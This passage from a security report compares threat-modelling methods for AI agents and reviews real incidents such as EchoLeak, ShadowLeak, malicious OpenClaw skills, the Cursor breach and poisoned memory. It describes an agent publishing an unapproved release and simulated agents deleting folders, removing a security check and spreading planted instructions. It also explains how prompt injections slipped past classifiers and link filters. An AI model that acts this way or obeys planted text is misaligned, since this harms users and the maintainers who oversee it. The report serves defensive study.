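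The unapproved release is harder to find this way. The agent uses its own credential, the registry accepts it and the log records what happened, so nobody has spoofed an identity or gained a new permission. Beyer observes that elevation of privilege covers people who lack permission for an action, and that STRIDE offers little help with people who have permission and use it harmfully. Beyer is describing administrators and other human insiders, but the description fits the agent well. An analyst could still classify the release as elevation of privilege because the agent went beyond its task, but would probably do so only if they had already thought of the failure.

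### Attack trees

To build an attack tree, the analyst puts an attacker's goal at the root and works backwards, adding branches for the ways of reaching it. If branches are joined by OR, any one of them is enough, while branches joined by AND must all hold. The analyst divides the branches until they reach concrete steps, and can then attach a safeguard, a cost or a likelihood to each.

A vague goal such as "compromise the agent" produces a vague tree. Schneider recommends writing the goal as an "evil user story", modelled on the sentences that software teams use to describe what a customer needs. The maintainers might write: "As a stranger with an account on the issue tracker, I want the project to publish my code, so that it runs on every user's machine." At a general level, the tree has four branches, joined by OR:

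- The stranger steals the publishing secret through the agent. This requires all of the following (AND):
  - the stranger's text reaches the prompt, through a bug report, a web page or a package (OR)
  - the agent follows the text
  - the container holds the publishing secret
  - the agent can send the secret out, to an outside address or into a public file (OR)
- The agent publishes the stranger's code itself (AND):
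  - the stranger's text reaches the prompt
  - the agent follows the text
  - the container holds the publishing secret
- A malicious package takes the secret without any help from the model (AND):
  - the agent installs the package
  - the container holds the publishing secret
  - the package can connect to the registry or to another address
- The stranger's code enters the repository and a maintainer releases it (AND):
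  - the stranger's text reaches the prompt
  - the agent follows the text
  - the agent can change the main branch by itself, or a maintainer approves the change without noticing the problem (OR)
  - a maintainer publishes the next release

Three of the four branches require the container to hold the publishing secret, so removing the secret blocks all three. No other single safeguard does as well. A filter for planted instructions would make three branches less likely to succeed without blocking any, and it would do nothing about the malicious package. Blocking unlisted addresses would still leave the repository and the registry within reach. The maintainers could move the secret to a separate release job that only they can start. They would then have to rely on careful review of the agent's changes to guard against the remaining branch.

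Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, drew trees for a larger system, a healthcare assistant with access to patient records. They considered three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access to them. Conventional intrusions, attacks on the model and planted prompts often converged on a few choke points, where one defence could affect many paths. To compare the paths, they scored each step with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for rating software flaws. Where no published flaw matched a step, as happens with attacks specific to language models, they had to make assumptions, so the scores for prompt injection are closer to structured judgement than to measurement.

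Schneider also recommends quickly checking every kind of session an agent runs for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, takes in text from unvetted sources, and can send information out. The coding agent has all three as soon as it opens a public bug report. Schneider would redesign any such session to remove one of them, whatever the tree suggests about the individual steps.

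Attack trees help an analyst examine a goal in depth, but as Beyer points out, the analyst has to identify the goal first. The unapproved release has no attacker, so there is no obvious goal to put at the root of the tree. Schneider addresses this by treating each agent as a potential adversary, since an outsider might hijack it or it might go wrong by itself. The maintainers could then write: "As a coding agent that can't run the tests, I want to publish a release, so that I can see whether the fix works." The tree for this story is very short, requiring only that the agent decides to publish and that the container holds the secret. Keeping the secret elsewhere works here too, although the maintainers might never have written the story without some reason to suspect their own agent.

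### MAESTRO

In February 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a framework designed for agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that older methods, including STRIDE, give too little help with unpredictable decisions, attacks on machine learning and interactions between agents. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each, about 50 in all.

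The analyst sorts the parts of the system into the layers, picks out the relevant threats, and looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. They then rate each threat by likelihood and impact, plan safeguards and keep monitoring. The output is a rated list of threats with a plan for the most important ones. For the coding agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Layer | In the coding agent | A relevant threat from Huang's lists |
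|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger in the model changes its behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Bug reports and documentation | An attacker alters data that the agent uses |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The scaffolding | A software library in the scaffolding is malicious |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The build container | An attacker moves from the container to other systems |
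| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and test results | Logs expose sensitive information |
| 6. Security and compliance | Any AI tool that checks the agent's code | An attacker evades the checking tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The issue tracker, the registry and the library's users | An attacker manipulates the agent into misusing its tools |

This exercise covers parts of the system that the maintainers' table of data flows leaves out, such as the logs and the origin of the model. Its cross-layer step is also suited to analysing the planted bug report, which enters with the agent's data, influences the model, passes through the scaffolding as a command and takes effect in the container. Leath and Huang found a similar chain in their scan. A user's text went to the model, and the model's output went without a permission check to tools that could run commands, change files and query a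 database.

The lists are uneven, though. Layer 7 has 13 of the 50 or so threats, and several of these, such as fake reviews in a marketplace for agents, would be no use to the maintainers. None of the seven lists includes prompt injection by name. Huang mentions it later, as something a user types into a conversational system, and recommends input validation and safety filters. By the three tests, the guidance was *timely*, because EchoLeak came a few months later. But it *named* only the direct form of the attack, and the suggested measures would do little against a bug report written in ordinary English.

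Uninstructed actions also get brief treatment. Huang criticises older frameworks for neglecting agents whose goals drift from what their owners intended. This is relevant, but the example is a trading agent that someone has corrupted, and the Layer 7 entry on changed goals assumes an attacker. Maintainers could apply this material to the unapproved release, but they would have to do most of the reasoning themselves.

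*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, then tested two of the threats. One test replayed network traffic to overload the agent, and the other altered the log file that served as its memory. Both delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load, so the threats were real. The tests don't show that MAESTRO finds more threats than older methods do, because STRIDE's six categories already include overloading a system and altering its data.

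### STPA and its security extension

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where people use it on aircraft and autonomous vehicles, among other things. The analyst starts from the losses that the system's owners can't accept, and then looks for commands within the system that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps, which the maintainers could apply as follows:

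1. They identify losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something that people value, for example when users of the library run malicious code. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Two hazards here are that the registry offers a release no maintainer has approved (H-1), and that someone outside the project can read one of its credentials (H-2).
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The maintainers instruct the agent, and the agent sends commands to the container, which can change the repository and the registry. Test results go back to the agent, and the agent's closing message goes back to the maintainers.
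3. They take each command in turn and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. They work out why the unsafe command might occur, and use the reasons to choose safeguards.

The third step has a fixed structure because Leveson and Thomas recognise four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command that publishes a release.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent doesn't publish an urgent security fix that a maintainer has told it to release |
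| Giving the command | The agent publishes code that no maintainer has approved |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent publishes approved code before the tests finish |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | Not applicable, because publishing is a single event |

The analyst writes each result as an "unsafe control action", which states who gives the command, what it is, in what circumstances it is unsafe and which hazard it leads to. Two of the maintainers' might be:

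- UCA-1: The agent publishes a release when its task is only to propose a fix and no maintainer has approved the code [H-1].
- UCA-2: The agent runs a command that reveals the publishing secret when it can also post text in public [H-2].

The first does not require an attacker. In the fourth step, the maintainers might find that the agent can't run the tests and treats a release as a way to try out its fix. Or they may have told it to "make sure the bug is fixed" without saying who may publish. They could give the agent a working test environment and clearer instructions, and keep the publishing secret away from it. Only withholding the secret would still work if the agent misunderstood its task.

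An agent might print its environment variables while investigating a fault, or because an attacker planted a bug report telling it to. STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's 2013 security extension of STPA, adds deliberate causes like the planted report at the fourth step and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. Analysts therefore don't have to decide at the start whether they are looking for attackers or accidents.

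This makes STPA the best of the four methods at finding the unapproved release, even though its handbook predates agents of this kind and doesn't describe the failure. The method requires the analyst to consider when publishing would be wrong, whatever the reason. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an unsafe command can result even when every component operates properly. In the maintainers' case, the container would run the command it received, and the registry would correctly accept a valid secret.

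The analyst can also restate each hazard as a requirement that prevents it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for advanced AI systems and adds "if-then" requirements for what should happen once a hazard occurs. For H-1, the requirement would be that the registry must never offer an unapproved release. The maintainers could add that if one appears, they must be able to withdraw it and warn users.

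A requirement like this still has to be enforced. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in an email to the colleagues involved, so private information leaks without any attacker. Doshi and colleagues derived a requirement from this example and turned it into a precise rule: no email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient. Separate software would check every tool call before it ran and, depending on the rule, block it, allow it or ask the user. Other rules can require one action to follow another.

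Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a mathematical model of the agent. Without the rules, an automated search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With them, it found no such sequences up to a fixed length. They had not yet built the checking software for real agents, and the rules work only if tools label their data correctly. For the coding agent, one rule could block any credential from entering a public file, and another could require a maintainer's approval before each release. But the researchers chose a narrow agent because it is hard to state precise requirements for a general one, and an agent that can run almost any command is closer to a general agent.

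STPA analyses worst cases, so it does not estimate which failures are likely, although the analyst can rank results by the seriousness of the loss. Its diagram of commands and feedback also shows poorly where information goes, and a secret can travel through files and logs that no command mentions. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec's coverage of matters other than safety and adapts the method to follow data instead, with vehicle software updates as the example. The maintainers could get much of the same benefit by keeping their table of data flows beside the control structure.

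### Using a taxonomy without turning it into a checklist

None of these methods supplies everything an analyst needs to know about attacks. An analyst who has never heard of indirect prompt injection could work through all 54 STRIDE questions and accept every reassuring answer. A taxonomy of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS, helps fill that gap.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare analysis shows how this can work. In earlier research on the same assistant, they applied STRIDE to each part of the data-flow diagram. They then combined entries from ATLAS, which describe what attackers can do, with OWASP's list for language-model applications and with threats to conventional infrastructure. They used the diagram to identify where in the system these threats would matter, assigned them to eight boundaries, and used them to build the attack trees.

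The analysis becomes a checklist if the analyst only goes down the taxonomy asking whether each technique applies, and they will then find only what it covers. They would have no reason to consider an agent publishing a release unprompted, because that isn't an attacker's technique. The taxonomy also wouldn't show them that one secret lies on three different paths, because that depends on how the maintainers arranged their container. Beyer similarly says that ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, describes how known adversaries behave but not what a particular system must protect.

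For this reason, Schneider uses taxonomies late in the process. He first traces attack paths through the system, then labels each step with an OWASP entry, and finally uses MAESTRO's layers to check for parts he missed. The labels also help him find controls. In May 2026 OWASP published a table linking its ten agent risks to AIUC-1, an agent standard that independent auditors use to certify companies. OWASP warns that a link "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". Schneider found that some safeguards his analysis called for had no matching requirement, including a kill switch for a compromised agent. A team working only from the standard could easily leave the switch out. A team that wants one can use the threat model as its written justification.

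### Skill, stopping points and comparison

A fair objection to threat modelling is that the results depend on who does it. Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that newcomers to STPA, as with most techniques, need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Small open-source projects rarely have such an instructor. A fixed format helps somewhat, because a reviewer can quickly see when an unsafe control action lacks its circumstances or its hazard, but it doesn't help much with failures that nobody on the team has imagined. Control catalogues help an inexperienced team more with those failures.

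Threat modelling also has no obvious end, unlike a checklist, which ends at its last item whether or not the system is safe. An analyst can finish STRIDE's 54 questions, and Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe command are provably complete. But each unsafe command can have any number of causes, and the analyst has to decide when to stop looking for them. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new practitioners may get stuck at this stage, and proposes a more formal procedure that should make gaps easier to spot. A workable rule for a small team is to stop following a path once it reaches a safeguard that is outside the model and that the team has tested, and to record any paths that remain open.

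Comparing threat models is a more serious difficulty. Users of MAESTRO disagree about where prompt injection belongs. Leath and Huang put it in Layer 1, with the model, while Schneider assigns instructions hidden in a tool's description to Layer 3, with the scaffolding. Zambare and colleagues assign manipulated instructions to "Perception + Action", which isn't one of the seven layers. A company choosing between two agents would therefore learn little from the number of threats each supplier found at each layer, and a longer list might only mean that the analyst was more careful.

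Threat models made with different methods are best compared by their safeguards instead of their threats. "The agent's account cannot publish a release" means the same thing whether the team derived it from an attack tree or from STPA, and an outsider can test it. Safeguards are also where a threat model and a control catalogue fit together most naturally, because the catalogue provides common terms for the safeguards that the threat model shows are necessary.

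### Cost and automated threat modelling

A manual threat modelling session typically takes 90 to 120 minutes and involves people from several teams, and most systems need more than one session. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures as background to a less labour-intensive alternative. Its tool, developed at Amazon Web Services, uses language models to read a program's source code, propose threats, draw an attack tree for each and suggest safeguards. The tool also matches each attack step to a technique in ATT&CK. People can correct its output at three points in the process.

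Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications, and it produced 12 threats and an average of about 240 attack steps for each. They later repeated the runs to measure time and cost, and the six that finished took an average of about nine minutes and $7.78 per application. The threats, trees and safeguards scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. Only 29% of the matches to ATT&CK were defensible, which Leo and colleagues traced to the component that matches steps by similarity of wording.

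The same language model was also tested on doing the whole analysis in one go. This simpler version cost $1.33, scored higher on threats and safeguards, and got 63% of the matches right. It scored slightly lower on attack trees and was far less thorough, averaging 87 attack steps. A small team that mainly wants ideas to discuss could reasonably start with it.

These scores are limited evidence. Language models rated the items and human experts confirmed the ratings, so errors that the models share could go unnoticed. The raters judged whether each item was sound, so the scores are little help in judging whether important threats were missing. None of the sample applications was a coding agent. However, the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and current models would probably do better.

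*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. That would raise the maintainers' 54 questions to 63, and the extra ones would at least prompt them to think about planted instructions. ASTRIDE works from diagrams instead of source code, using image-reading models trained on about 1,200 artificial examples to find threats. In the paper's examples, the models found more threats after training. But the paper gives no accuracy figures, and the training results showed signs of overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely to cope well with new ones. A tool that works from a diagram also can't detect a connection that the diagram leaves out, such as the container's access to outside addresses.

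Automated tools can introduce risks too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The coding agent is exposed to the second hazard too. If a stranger can get text into the repository, an analysis tool that reads the repository may follow instructions in that text and leave out the threat the stranger intends to exploit. The maintainers should therefore treat the tool's output as a draft and give the tool only the credentials it needs.

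### Threat models that expire

A threat model describes a system at one point in time. Leath and Huang argue that teams often assess a system thoroughly at the start, but small changes then make the assessment obsolete. A developer connects a new tool, rewrites the standing instructions or gives the agent a memory, and nobody revisits the analysis.

Leath and Huang propose repeating the threat modelling automatically. Leath's scanner, TITO, compares the threats before and after each proposed code change and reports only the new ones. It can also block a change that introduces a serious threat. Scanning the agent with 169 data flows took about three seconds and identified nine threats, a much shorter list than the 1,014 questions a person would face. Leath and Huang don't report how many threats the tool missed or how many of its warnings were false. They say every agent with tools had critical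 findings, so the "critical" label does little to distinguish one agent from another, and the comparison between versions is probably more useful.

TITO analyses code and covers only the first three of MAESTRO's layers. Some of the most important changes to an agent happen outside the project's code, so they wouldn't trigger a scan. For example, a maintainer might widen the write token's permissions on the repository's settings page, or the provider might replace the model with a more capable one.

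*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires that safeguards always match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. To meet this requirement, the maintainers would have to write down what their threat model assumes about the agent's tools, permissions and model, and review these assumptions whenever one of the three changes. Keeping the publishing secret out of the container should be less affected by a change of model than most safeguards, but the maintainers would still need to check that a more capable agent couldn't find another way to start the release job.

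## Attacks through the content and tools an agent uses

Outsiders have already attacked real agents through several of the routes in the coding agent's attack tree. They can plant instructions in material an agent reads, supply or alter the tools it uses, leave false entries in its memory, or have one agent pass instructions to others.

Guidance can fail to prevent these attacks because it doesn't mention the danger, because it is too general to act on, or because the organisation didn't follow it even though it was good enough. To tell which, one has to know what guidance was available at the time. In early 2025, an organisation could consult SP 800-53 and OWASP's list for language-model applications, whose latest edition had come out in November 2024. OWASP's list for agents followed in December 2025, and the joint guidance from six agencies in May 2026.

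### Planted instructions

Researchers at the security company Aim discovered EchoLeak in January 2025. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. It put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

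Microsoft had safeguards at several points, and the attack got past each of them. The last column gives some of the SP 800-53 controls that Reddy and Gujral match to each step.

| Safeguard | Why it failed | Matching controls |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier looked for planted instructions | The email read like a normal request to a colleague | Input validation (SI-10), spam protection (SI-8) |
| Copilot could read only what the employee could read | It combined the outsider's email with internal files | Least privilege (AC-6) |
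| A filter removed outside links from answers | It missed an alternative way of writing a link | Information flow enforcement (AC-4), boundary protection (SC-7) |
| A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request | AC-4, SC-7 |

Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by attacks using the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

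OWASP's list for language-model applications easily passes the *named* test. One of its examples of prompt injection was a web page whose hidden instructions make a model "insert an image linking to a URL", which leaks the user's conversation. This is very close to EchoLeak, except that it uses a web page instead of an email. The closest match in SP 800-53 was a general warning that a program may treat an attacker's data as control information.

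*Controlled* is harder to judge, because Reddy and Gujral already knew how the attack worked when they matched every step to a control. AC-4, for example, requires an organisation to "enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information", but leaves the organisation to write the policy. A policy that stopped EchoLeak might forbid Copilot from combining an outsider's email with internal files whenever displaying the answer could trigger a request to another server. Someone who understood the attack could write that rule, but AC-4 is too general to have led anyone else to it.

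OWASP's advice was more specific, though it also fell short. It recommended marking outside content as untrusted, filtering inputs and outputs, limiting privileges and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. Microsoft already had filters, and few people would have considered answering an employee's question high-risk. OWASP admitted that "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention for prompt injection".

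The description was *timely*, since OWASP published it about two months before Aim reported the flaw. Microsoft had an even earlier warning. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim reported another way to do much the same thing.

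Researchers disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison has the better case, because EchoLeak had no known victims and so wasn't a confirmed breach either. Its new feature was that it needed no click, which removed the victim's last chance to notice something odd.

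A related attack in 2025, ShadowLeak, avoided the victim's computer and network. It used a planted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the agent's own servers, so the victim's employer might have no record of it. Even perfect boundary protection on the employer's network could therefore miss the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report. There was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

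Greater awareness has not ended these attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2026. An outsider could plant instructions in a sales enquiry form to take control of a company's agents and steal customer records, again without a click. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

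### Malicious or altered tools

Agents gain new abilities from add-ons such as extensions, skills and MCP servers. An extension is a program that runs inside another program, such as a code editor. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a task, sometimes with scripts attached. An MCP server offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An attacker can publish a malicious add-on or tamper with one that people already trust.

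An add-on such as a skill often gets all of the agent's access. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing isolates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to and doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

#### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with an extension for code editors. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that on 13 July someone added a prompt to the extension's public repository telling the assistant to wipe data. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (mbgsec, 2025) traces the attack to a proposed code change from an unknown account, and suggests that a badly configured workflow or loose permissions let it through. The attacker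 obtained an access token that let them change the code, and AWS (2025) confirmed that the change then went into a release automatically.

Amazon published the altered version on 17 July. Security researchers alerted the company on 23 July, and it released a clean version the next day. Amazon's safeguards had not stopped the malicious code, but AWS found that the attacker's syntax error had kept it from running, so no customer environment changed.

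The relevant guidance passes all three tests, but Amazon did not follow it. SP 800-53 had for years required organisations to enforce "access restrictions associated with changes to the system", and its least-privilege control limits what a build process may do. A token that couldn't change the code, or a release process that required a person's approval, would have stopped the attack. BeyondMachines quotes an AWS statement that called the weakness "a known issue".

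The new part was the attacker's payload, an instruction in English to an AI assistant, which a scanner for malicious code might not recognise. Controls on who can change the code still work whatever the change contains, so this matters less than it seems. The open-source maintainers are in a similar position, since their build container holds a write token and their agent reads text from strangers.

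#### OpenClaw skills, early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant whose users can install skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February. The skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading, social media management and other tasks, and their documentation persuaded people to install password-stealing malware.

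The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious, according to SC Media. Of those, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, which suggests a single attacker rather than hundreds of dishonest authors. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates Koi's discovery of the campaign to 1 February. Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42. Neither figure measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

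OWASP included an entry on malicious tools, packages and other components in its list for agents, published in December 2025, about two months before the discovery. SP 800-53 already contained suitable controls, including one that calls for policies "governing the installation of software by users" and another that allows only approved programs to run. The second would have stopped the password-stealing malware even if the documentation deceived a user.

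This guidance passes all three tests for a company with managed computers, but it was of little practical use to someone trying out a personal assistant at home, who had no security team to draw up a list of approved programs. ClawHub was better placed to act, by checking skills before it offered them.

Checking a skill once isn't enough, because attackers can change what it does after it is approved. Hoppe's *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed every marketplace check, the firm changed what was at the address. The firm sells security products, so it had an interest in an alarming result, but Hoppe found traces of the work on GitHub, including the review that approved the skill. TechRadar's *Experts warn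 malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that criminals have used a similar delay, copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads.

The standard defence is to pin an add-on, or fix it to one reviewed version. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell that undermined pinning in four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that the code they received matched it. An assessor who examined only the settings would have found pinning in place. To find the flaw, they would have had to substitute different code and see whether the agent detected the change.

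#### Cursor, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a malicious copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces how the attacker got that far:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks had exposed the key.
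2. The key gave access to stored records of coding agents' sessions, which Cursor kept for training models. A small number contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's internal services, where the attacker found more.
4. One of the stolen credentials allowed the attacker to put altered copies of the extension on the server that supplies Cursor's marketplace.

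Users had little chance of noticing the copy because it carried Anthropic's genuine extension ID (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the extension tried to open a permanent back door for remote logins. This failed on most machines because of errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights. The extension could still add the attacker's login key, send out details of the computer and leave scripts running, so removing it was not enough to clean the machine.

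SP 800-53 had covered the main weaknesses for years. One enhancement forbids unencrypted passwords and keys "embedded in applications or other forms of static storage", which applies to the credentials in the session records. Another control requires tools "to detect unauthorized changes" to software. The marketplace took its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry that never had the malware, so comparing the two copies should have revealed the change. The guidance was *named*, *controlled* and *timely* for each of these steps.

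Cursor had followed some of the guidance. It removed most credentials from its records, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed in them. Its monitoring detected the intrusion before the attacker published the extension. But the attacker needed only a few working credentials, and Cursor had not yet blocked every route. It began scanning more widely for stored credentials only after the attack. The danger from extensions was not new. Snyk describes an earlier case in which a malicious extension cost a Cursor user about $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

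The session records are the part specific to agents. They include whatever the agent read, so a company that would never put passwords in its own documents may still collect its customers' passwords in them. The joint guidance of May 2026 recommended that organisations keep good logs of what agents do, and the Cursor case is a reason to treat those logs as secrets.

Other attacks from late 2026 achieve the same result in different ways. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), from the anoni.net community, describes an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. This attack combines a planted instruction with a malicious tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on fake tools for cryptocurrency exchanges that start their malware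 before the agent makes its first tool call. A safeguard that inspects each of the agent's actions would be too late to stop the malware.

### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the state of a project, and the scaffolding adds relevant notes to later prompts. If an attacker gets an agent to write a false note, the attack can take effect days later, when the email or web page that carried it is no longer in the prompt. The agent then treats the attacker's text as established information about its user.

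In January 2026 the security company Radware published such an attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent. aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that it could steal a user's private information directly from ChatGPT's servers, so nothing suspicious appeared on the user's machine. It also planted entries in the assistant's long-term memory, which let the attack persist. The researchers were testing the product, so their result shows that the attack was possible, not that it harmed users. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four ways research teams broke AI agents over about ten days in July 2026.

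OWASP's list for agents included memory and context poisoning in December 2025, before the public knew of ZombieAgent but probably not before Radware found it. Researchers normally find a flaw months before they publish it, so whether the list was timely depends on which date is used.

An enhancement to SP 800-53's non-persistence control (SI-14) seems relevant. It tells organisations to "delete information when no longer needed", but none of the three baselines includes it. An agent's memory is kept because someone expects to need the information later, and the enhancement doesn't help an organisation distinguish a useful note from a planted one. Organisations could also easily apply non-persistence to the wrong thing. For example, the open-source maintainers could delete the build container after every bug fix and feel safe, while a planted note survived in a memory file stored elsewhere.

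A more useful control would limit who can write to the memory. The scaffolding could record the source of every note and require the user's approval to save any note the agent wrote after reading a stranger's text. Conventional software could enforce this, and an assessor could test it. But an agent that reads public bug reports all day would either remember very little or ask for approval very often.

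### Instructions that spread between agents

An attacker can plant an instruction for an agent to do something harmful and to copy the instruction into whatever it sends. If another agent reads the message and follows the instruction, the instruction spreads without further effort from the attacker. Computer worms have spread between machines in a similar way since the 1980s, although they relied on flaws in programs.

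OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding weaknesses, had found such instructions in June. According to Cross, an agent answering an email copied the whole planted message into its reply. In other tests, one agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and another removed a security check from a build script. Some tests used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a test in the messaging service Slack used GPT-5.5.

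OpenAI's examples all took place in simulation, and they show only one agent copying the instruction, not a chain of agents infecting each other. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP links"), reports on a malicious request that can spread further in the name of a trusted assistant. That is closer to a worm, but a real outbreak would need many connected agents that all comply.

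Miessler argues in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that an outbreak becomes much more likely as more people let AI read their email. A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that an infected agent sends 40 messages before anyone stops it, that 5% of recipients have an agent able to read and send mail, and that one in four of these agents passes on the malicious instruction. Each infection then causes 40 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.5 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. If 30% of recipients have such an agent, each infection causes three more on average and the outbreak grows, even though the models are no easier to fool. The real figures are unknown, but the example shows why the lack of outbreaks so far is weak evidence about the future.

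Guidance had described parts of this danger before OpenAI's discovery. OWASP's list for agents has entries for insecure communication between agents and for failures that cascade through connected systems, and the agencies warn in their joint guidance that one fault can spread. But OWASP's entry on communication is about forged or altered messages, and the reply in OpenAI's email example really does come from the agent that appears to have sent it. A digital signature would confirm that the reply was genuine, which might make the recipient's agent trust it more.

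SP 800-53 requires protection at a system's entry and exit points "to detect and eradicate malicious code", and a worm is a standard example of malicious code. Most organisations meet this requirement with antivirus software, which would not have detected a worm written as a paragraph of English. The requirement therefore covered the danger only in part.

Other measures would slow an outbreak. Cross suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files. In the arithmetic above, a limit of five messages per agent would reduce new infections from three to fewer than one. The agencies had already recommended human approval for high-impact actions and limits on agents' access, so guidance based on general principles was timely even though nobody had written it with a worm in mind. OpenAI has begun training its models to resist copying such instructions.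 That should lower the share of agents that comply, but it can't be the only safeguard because one persuasive version of the instructions could reach many agents built on the same model.

### Old problems in new settings

Many security specialists say the problems in cases like these are old, a view the cases give mixed support. They see EchoLeak as a failure to handle untrusted input and malicious skills as a supply-chain problem, and they attribute most of the damage to giving a program more access than it needs. If they are right, organisations need little new guidance and should apply what they already have.

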